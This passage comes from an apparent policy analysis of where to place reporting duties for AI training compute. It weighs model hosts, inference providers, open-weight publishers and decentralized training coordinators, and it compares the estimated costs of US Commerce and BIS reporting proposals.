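Most of what a host knows about a model is on the model's page, where the government can read it too. The host can work out the number of parameters from the file's size, but it can't calculate the training compute unless the publisher discloses the amount of training data. Under the EU guidelines, the duties stay with the publisher, because a host does not become a model's provider when someone else uploads the model to its repository.

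The host could instead report who downloads a model. That would be much more intrusive and would yield very little information, because most people who download a model do nothing of interest to a regulator, and anyone who has the file can pass it on. A website that required identification would also lose users to one that didn't, and Treasury's rule on crypto front-ends would have had the same weakness. Hosts seem useful for little more than keeping a register of large releases.

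### Firms that rent out inference

Running a finished model is called inference, and many companies pay a host to do it. Most people have little choice but to do the same with the largest open models. At four bits per parameter, the precision InfoQ reports Moonshot used for most of K2 Thinking, K3's weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. Holding them in memory would take 18 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. Kraakman's condition that users have no easy alternative therefore holds fairly well for models of this size, though it fails for small models that fit on a laptop.

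Like an exchange, an inference host has an account for each customer and bills them. It can report figures it already has: how much computing each customer used and, if it offers training as Fireworks does, how much went into modifying a model.

If the government wants to know what customers use the model for, the host would have to read their questions and the model's answers, which may include medical problems, unpublished code or legal advice. These reveal far more than a list of crypto sales. A customer with something to hide might move to a host in another country or buy a server. Still, reporting only large modifications would cost little and expose very little, and it would have covered a case like Composer 2.

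### The original publisher

The publisher of an open-weight model knows more about the original training than anyone else, and it is usually a company that regulators can identify and locate. It could be required to report the training run, safety test results and planned release date, much as the developer of a closed model would be. European or American regulators may have trouble enforcing this duty against a Chinese company, but the same is true for closed models.

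After releasing a model's weights, the publisher knows very little about who runs it. Moonshot said that it was working with inference firms before it released K3's weights, so it presumably knows some of the largest hosts, but it cannot observe a company that downloads the weights and runs the model privately.

A government could make publishers register everyone who downloads a model. In the EU, this could conflict with the open-source exemption, because processing users' personal data in connection with access may count as monetisation unless it is only for non-commercial security purposes. The Commission would have to explain whether registration for a regulator falls within that exception. Registration would also give publishers a customer list to protect, as a crypto exchange has, but without an exchange's ability to see what those customers do next.

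### Openness as a substitute for reports

Advocates of open models object to secrecy as well as paperwork. Open Athena, a non-profit-style effort to develop AI in public, supports Marin, a project that publishes its code, experiments and training logs. "The frontier of AI shouldn't be built inside a black box," Open Athena's founder, David Siegel, says in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026). Marin's latest model uses 23 billion parameters at a time and was to train on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December 2026, which comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Anyone could watch the run as it happened, so a confidential report to a ministry would have added almost nothing to what was already public.

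That is a good argument for exempting projects like Marin, but a weaker one for exempting everyone who publishes weights. The finished weights do not show how many operations the training took or what the developer found in its tests. Moonshot published a technical report with K3, but was free to choose what to include.

The argument for wider duties, which the Commission's April draft partly reflected, is that a modifier may add abilities or remove safeguards that the original publisher never tested. But a Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses do not develop their own general-purpose models. These businesses depend on modifying other people's models, so they would have borne much of the cost of a low threshold.

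How urgent this is depends on the gap between open and closed models. The gap in compute is wide. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) implies that Grok 4, a closed model from 2025, took up to about 6 × 10^26 operations to train, about 60 times the estimate for K3. The gap in ability is smaller, as DeepSeek showed when its open R1 nearly matched OpenAI's o1. While a gap remains, reports from the leading closed developers give a government some warning. That warning is useful because a government can act on a closed model after its release but can do very little about weights that people have already downloaded.

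### Training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread one training run over several of their own data centres from communities that train a model together over the internet. People often confuse the two. A company that owns all the sites can report the whole run, however far apart they are, so only community training raises a new question about who should report.

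The difficulty for community projects is communication. Chips in a data centre exchange data through connections thousands of times faster than a home internet line, so the projects compress what they send and send it less often. These are some of the largest runs they have reported, with compute estimated from the number of parameters and tokens:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Who could take part |
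|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved contributors |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with the hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Anyone with the hardware |

Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind and report that it was broadly competitive with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in data centres on nearly twice as much text. Not everyone could join, because each participant needed at least eight B200 chips. *Orion-100B*, from Macrocosmos, a company with a rival method, puts the cost of that hardware at about $50 an hour and says almost no one can join on those terms.

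Pluralis-8B was open to more people. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips, trained it over 40 days. The network got 63% as much training out of its computing power as a conventional cluster of H100s would have.

These runs are small by the standards of leading developers. A data centre could match Covenant-72B's compute with about 150 H100s in 90 days. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4. But their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

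Epoch AI doubts that the projects will do so this decade, mainly because they would struggle to gather enough chips. It compares them with Folding@home, a volunteer protein-simulation project that at its peak had enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. A network with around $30 billion of equipment, as much as Bitcoin's, could reach 3 × 10^27. These figures are so far apart that the forecast depends mostly on whether anyone finds a way to pay contributors.

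### Who could report a shared run

Asking every contributor to report would be a poor choice. On average, each of the 330 machines that trained Pluralis-8B did less than 10^20 operations, and its owner held only part of the model. The authority would get hundreds of small reports from people who know little about the model as a whole.

The projects have coordinators. In Pluralis-8B, a component called the Authorizer admits each machine and assigns it to a part of the model, and the company Pluralis hosts services that save the model's progress and monitor the run. The system therefore differs from a trading program that nobody controls, even though Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever holds all of the model's weights. In Covenant-72B, a validator scored the contributions and chose which to use. The team lengthened the training schedule when fewer contributors than expected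 took part, did the final fine-tuning itself and published the weights.

A coordinator like that knows the size of the model and the number of tokens, so it can calculate the training compute without identifying any contributors. Similarly, when a consortium develops a model, the EU typically treats the coordinator or the consortium itself as the provider, depending on the facts and the contracts. FATF's test of "control or sufficient influence" would probably identify the same people.

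The reporting duty would be harder to place if a project needed no coordinator. Whoever published the model could report instead, but Pluralis also wants networks whose weights nobody can extract, so that the contributors keep the model's value. Such a model might never have a publisher. Its users would still have to reach it through some service, and the operator of that service might be the only party left who could be required to report.

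None of the four runs comes near the thresholds for reporting, although all but INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B exceed the EU's 10^23 line for general-purpose models. Because the thresholds are fixed, the projects could reach them long before they catch up with the frontier. At 20-fold growth a year, a successor to Covenant-72B would pass 10^25 operations in about a year and 10^26 in under two. The Folding@home comparison makes 10^25 plausible and 10^26 much less so. At 10^25, the EU would expect a notice, safety tests and incident reports from a coordinator that may have a small staff and no data centre of its own.

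## What compute reporting costs at each placement

All the official figures for the cost of compute reporting in the United States are forecasts. The Commerce Department estimated the burden of both its 2024 proposals, but neither is in force, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the IaaS proposal as not yet enacted. No scheme of this kind has produced measured costs. The forecasts are rough, but the four possible placements differ so much that even rough figures are useful:

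| Who reports | Number of parties | Yearly cost | What it misses | Who bears most of the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud providers only | About 25 | $271,000 to $2.3 million | Self-hosted training, and customers hidden behind resellers | Large cloud companies |
| All providers and resellers | Up to 1,837 | Up to $171.7 million | Self-hosted training | Small resellers |
| Developers and cluster owners | 0 to 15 in 2024 | 5,000 hours, or $750,000 at an assumed $150 an hour | Anything below the thresholds, and foreign companies training abroad | Large AI and cloud companies |
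| Everyone who trains or modifies a model | 100,000 (assumed) | $20 million to file (assumed), and more to read | People who don't file | Individuals, researchers and small firms |

The first two rows use estimates for the IaaS proposal, which would also have missed American developers because it covered only foreign customers.

### Twenty-five firms or 1,837

The Department of Commerce expected the IaaS proposal to cost companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, a 634-fold range.

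Most of the gap comes from the number of firms. The low estimate counts 25 core providers and assumes that they sell all their services directly. The high estimate adds all 1,812 US companies that the Census Bureau classed as telecommunications resellers in 2020. The department admits that most of them probably don't resell cloud services, but it included them because it had no data on how many do.

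The rest of the gap, a factor of nearly nine, comes from different assumptions about each firm:

| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that need a new identification programme | 20 of 25 | All 1,837 |
| New accounts to check, per firm per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Updates to the programme each year | 1 | 3 |
| A manager's time for each update | Half a week | Two weeks |

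At the high end, checking customers costs $71.5 million and updating the programmes costs $72.8 million, together 84% of the total. Handling reports on AI training and paperwork from foreign resellers costs at most $15.2 million, so the AI part of the proposal accounts for less than a tenth of the total.

If the rule covered only the 25 core providers, the total would be about $2.3 million, even at the high estimate's cost per firm. The department considered exempting small firms but decided against it, because a hacker can launch an attack from a small provider as well as from a large one. That is a good reason to check small providers' customers for hackers, but it is a weak reason to make those providers report training runs, because a run of 10^26 operations needs tens of thousands of chips and few small resellers could supply them. Exempting small resellers would therefore lose very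 few training reports, as long as the exemption didn't cover a small company that resells very large blocks of chips.

The department counted only what US companies would spend on teaching foreign resellers the rules and processing their paperwork, so its totals leave out the resellers' own costs. The department also assumed that a provider could report a training run in 20 minutes on average, which is hard to believe when the report has to cover four years of security breaches. But even if each report took 200 hours, it would cost $30,000 at an assumed $150 an hour, or about 0.02% of a $140 million order for chips.

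### The critics' figures

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) represents cloud, web-hosting and domain-name companies, most of them small or medium-sized. It told the department that costs would be far higher than estimated. The department had priced an identity check at $39, for 20 minutes of a manager's time, but the coalition cited a survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review. One member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme. The coalition also argued that the proposal's definition of a cloud service fits a different Census category much better, which has over 17,000 firms.

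At $500 each, the checks alone would cost about $920 million a year, based on the department's high count of firms and accounts. That is probably too high, because banks also look into where a customer's money comes from, which a web host wouldn't need to do for someone renting a small server. But the department's figure of $39 leaves out the cost of building the system that does the checking, so it is probably too low.

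The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, doubts that the checks would work. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* argues that the customers the government most wants to find will use stolen payment details, hide behind shell companies or buy accounts that someone else has already verified. Providers would have to examine identity documents remotely, in many languages, because electronic identification isn't widely available. The coalition cites a presidential advisory committee that found in 2023 that identity checks would be unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. The committee also said that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous studies of the trade-offs, so its finding rests on expert judgement.

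These objections are strong against checking everyone who rents a server but weaker against checking the largest customers, because a stolen credit card can't cover the bill for 32,500 chips. A shell company could still place the order, but a provider has plenty of time and money to investigate who owns a customer about to spend $140 million.

Supporters of reporting can reply that a high compute threshold exempts nearly everyone. When BIS proposed the 10^26 threshold for developers in September 2024, it stated in the Federal Register notice that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". This reply works for reports on training runs but not for the IaaS proposal's identity checks, which had no compute threshold. Much of the argument over cost is about those checks, and a government could require the training reports without them.

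The coalition also suggested making the training reports cheaper to produce by letting providers rely on a customer's own statement about whether it is training a covered model. That would suit small providers, but a provider that only forwards such statements adds little to what the developer could tell the government directly. The rule would need to require providers to check each statement against the customer's bill.

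### Fifteen companies at most

BIS estimated that its cluster-reporting proposal would take respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, and gave no dollar figure. If 15 companies had to report, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The Department of Commerce's paperwork estimates for the IaaS proposal total about 373,000 hours in the first year, about 75 times as many. That total uses the midpoint between the department's low and high counts of firms.

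Two months of work looks like a low estimate for filing four notices a year and answering detailed questions about security and safety tests. But ten times as much work would cost each company $500,000 at the same assumed $150 an hour, less than half a percent of the price of one reportable run. The companies already run many of these tests, so much of the extra work would be writing up the results.

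The count of 15 is already old, and many more models are likely to pass 10^26 operations in the next few years. BIS also expected more companies to report, but noted that it could limit the increase by updating the thresholds. The number of reporting companies should grow more slowly than the number of models, because one developer may train several.

For the same money, this placement covers American companies that train on their own hardware, which neither cloud placement does. But the government can compare the developer's report with a cloud provider's only when the developer rents computing power.

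### A report from everyone

No official estimate exists of what it would cost to require reports from everyone who trains or modifies a model, so every number here is an assumption except the government's cost of reading a report. If 100,000 people and organisations train or modify a model in a year, and each spends two hours on a report at $100 an hour, filing would cost $20 million.

Reviewing the reports would cost more. For the IaaS proposal, the department estimated that reviewing 500 notifications would cost the government $409,200, or $818 each. But its stated inputs (two officials, ten hours each, $102.30 an hour) multiply to $1,023,000, or $2,046 each. At those rates, reviewing 100,000 reports would cost between $82 million and $205 million. Software could read most of them instead, but anyone who had removed a model's safeguards for a bad purpose would not file a report.

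### Cost per reportable run

A total doesn't show what a government gets for the money. A better measure, for a duty on cloud providers, is

cost per reportable run = customers screened × cost per check ÷ runs above the threshold

The department's high estimate implies 1,837,000 checks a year at $39 each, or $71.5 million. Nobody has published a count of the foreign training runs above 10^26 operations on US clouds. If there are ten a year, the checks cost $7.2 million per report. The low estimate implies 2,000 checks, or about $7,800 per report.

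The alternative is to screen only customers who rent enough compute to reach the threshold, as Egan and Heim proposed. These checks should be more thorough, so the table prices them at $4,500, the top of the coalition's range for banks. The numbers of runs and of large customers are assumptions:

| Threshold | Runs per year (assumed) | Cost per run if providers screen all customers | Large customers screened (assumed) | Cost per run if providers screen only those |
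|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10 | $7.2 million | 50 | $22,500 |
| 10^25 | 100 | $715,000 | 1,000 | $45,000 |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | $72,000 | 20,000 | $90,000 |

If providers screen every customer, raising the threshold leaves the cost of checks at $71.5 million and reduces the number of reports the government receives. In a year when no foreign company trained a covered model on a US cloud, the government would receive none. If providers screen only large customers, raising the threshold from 10^24 to 10^26 cuts the total cost from $90 million to $225,000.

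The last column rises as the threshold falls because many customers rent a moderate amount of compute for other purposes, such as running a finished model. The table assumes that providers screen 5 customers for each reportable run at 10^26, 10 at 10^25 and 20 at 10^24. If they screened 5 at every threshold, the cost would be $22,500 in every row. At the lowest threshold, thorough checks on large customers could cost more per run than quick checks on all customers.

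Counting the full cost of the identity checks as a cost of the training reports is a little unfair, since the checks were mainly meant to help investigators trace hackers. But a government that only wants to know about large training runs has no reason to pay for the checks.

### Trade secrets

None of these figures includes what a developer might lose by reporting. ITIF argues that foreign customers don't want the US government to know how and why they use cloud services, and that some of this information is a trade secret. Even a report giving only a training run's size and end date could let a rival who saw it make a good guess about the developer's next release.

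Where the duty sits determines who learns the developer's secrets, and on this point self-reporting is clearly better for the developer. Under the IaaS proposal, the developer would have had to tell its cloud provider how it protects its weights. That provider may be a competitor, as Google is to the AI developers that rent its chips. Under the cluster-reporting proposal, the developer would have told only BIS, which called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

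The size of the risk is still open to argument. The Coinbase breach is evidence that criminals will target a valuable store of customer records, but a few hundred training reports would be far easier to guard than a database that support staff use every day.

### Large firms and small ones

The official figures give some support to the claim that reporting rules favour large companies. In the department's high estimate, keeping an identification programme up to date costs each firm about $39,600 a year, however many customers it has. That is about $40 per customer for a provider with 1,000 customers and about four cents for one with a million. A small provider that also had to spend $1 million to set up its programme might do better to leave the business. About 99% of the resellers in the high estimate have 500 employees or fewer, while four large providers dominate the market.

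The proposal allowed a provider to adopt another provider's programme instead of writing its own. The department assumed in its totals that no provider would do this, so it probably overstated the cost to small firms that could share a programme.

The coalition raises another worry about resellers, whose customer lists are often their most valuable asset. If a reseller had to share its list with the company that owns the servers, that company could offer the same customers a lower price.

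When the duty falls on developers, a threshold of 10^26 operations is the main protection for small companies, because a developer that can't afford a $140 million training run has nothing to report. That protection weakens as chips get cheaper, unless the government raises the threshold.

### Universities and open research

BIS's definition of a company included academic institutions and research centres, but hardly any of them could afford a run of 10^26 operations. BIS also planned a separate survey, with a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. At $2 per chip-hour, a run that size costs about $140,000, which a university laboratory could pay for from a research grant. Such a laboratory has no compliance department, so the researchers would probably do the reporting.

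Researchers abroad would notice the IaaS proposal's identity checks more than its training reports. A doctoral student who needs a few chips for an afternoon might have to wait while a provider checked her passport. The coalition also fears for people under repressive governments who rely on private connections through US companies, because the proposal would cover "proxy services".

A reporting duty on everyone who trains or modifies a model would affect open research most, because so much of it consists of small changes to other people's models. Two hours of paperwork would be a nuisance for a company but could easily put off a volunteer who expected to spend an evening on the project. These effects are plausible, but the critics offer no measurements of them.

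### Going abroad or buying the hardware

ITIF and the coalition both predict that foreign customers would leave US cloud providers to avoid the checks. If US providers sell foreigners $50 billion of computing a year (an assumed figure), losing 0.35% of those sales would match the department's high estimate of the entire compliance cost. Lost sales aren't the same as lost profit, but they could easily be the larger part of the cost, and the department did not estimate them.

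The evidence for displacement comes from finance, where offshore depositors and Danish crypto investors moved some of their business after disclosure rules were introduced. It applies best to small cloud customers, who can rent a server from a European company in a few minutes. A developer that needs 32,500 connected chips has far fewer alternatives. If a Chinese developer chooses a data centre outside the United States, the Remote Access Rule may still require the operator to identify it. Checking every customer would therefore mostly drive away those who did not need to be reported.

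Foreign governments could also push customers away from American providers. ITIF notes that France's security label for cloud services effectively excludes American firms, out of concern that US law could give Washington access to data they hold abroad. ITIF expects other governments to use reports on AI training as a similar excuse to exclude them. This argument at least has a precedent, though France also had commercial reasons to favour its own providers.

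Buying hardware is a much more expensive way to avoid reporting. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, 32,500 H100s cost almost $1 billion, excluding the building and electricity. No company would spend that to avoid a $4,500 check. Some will buy the chips anyway because they expect to use them for years, and if only cloud providers have to report, the government will no longer receive reports on those companies' training runs.
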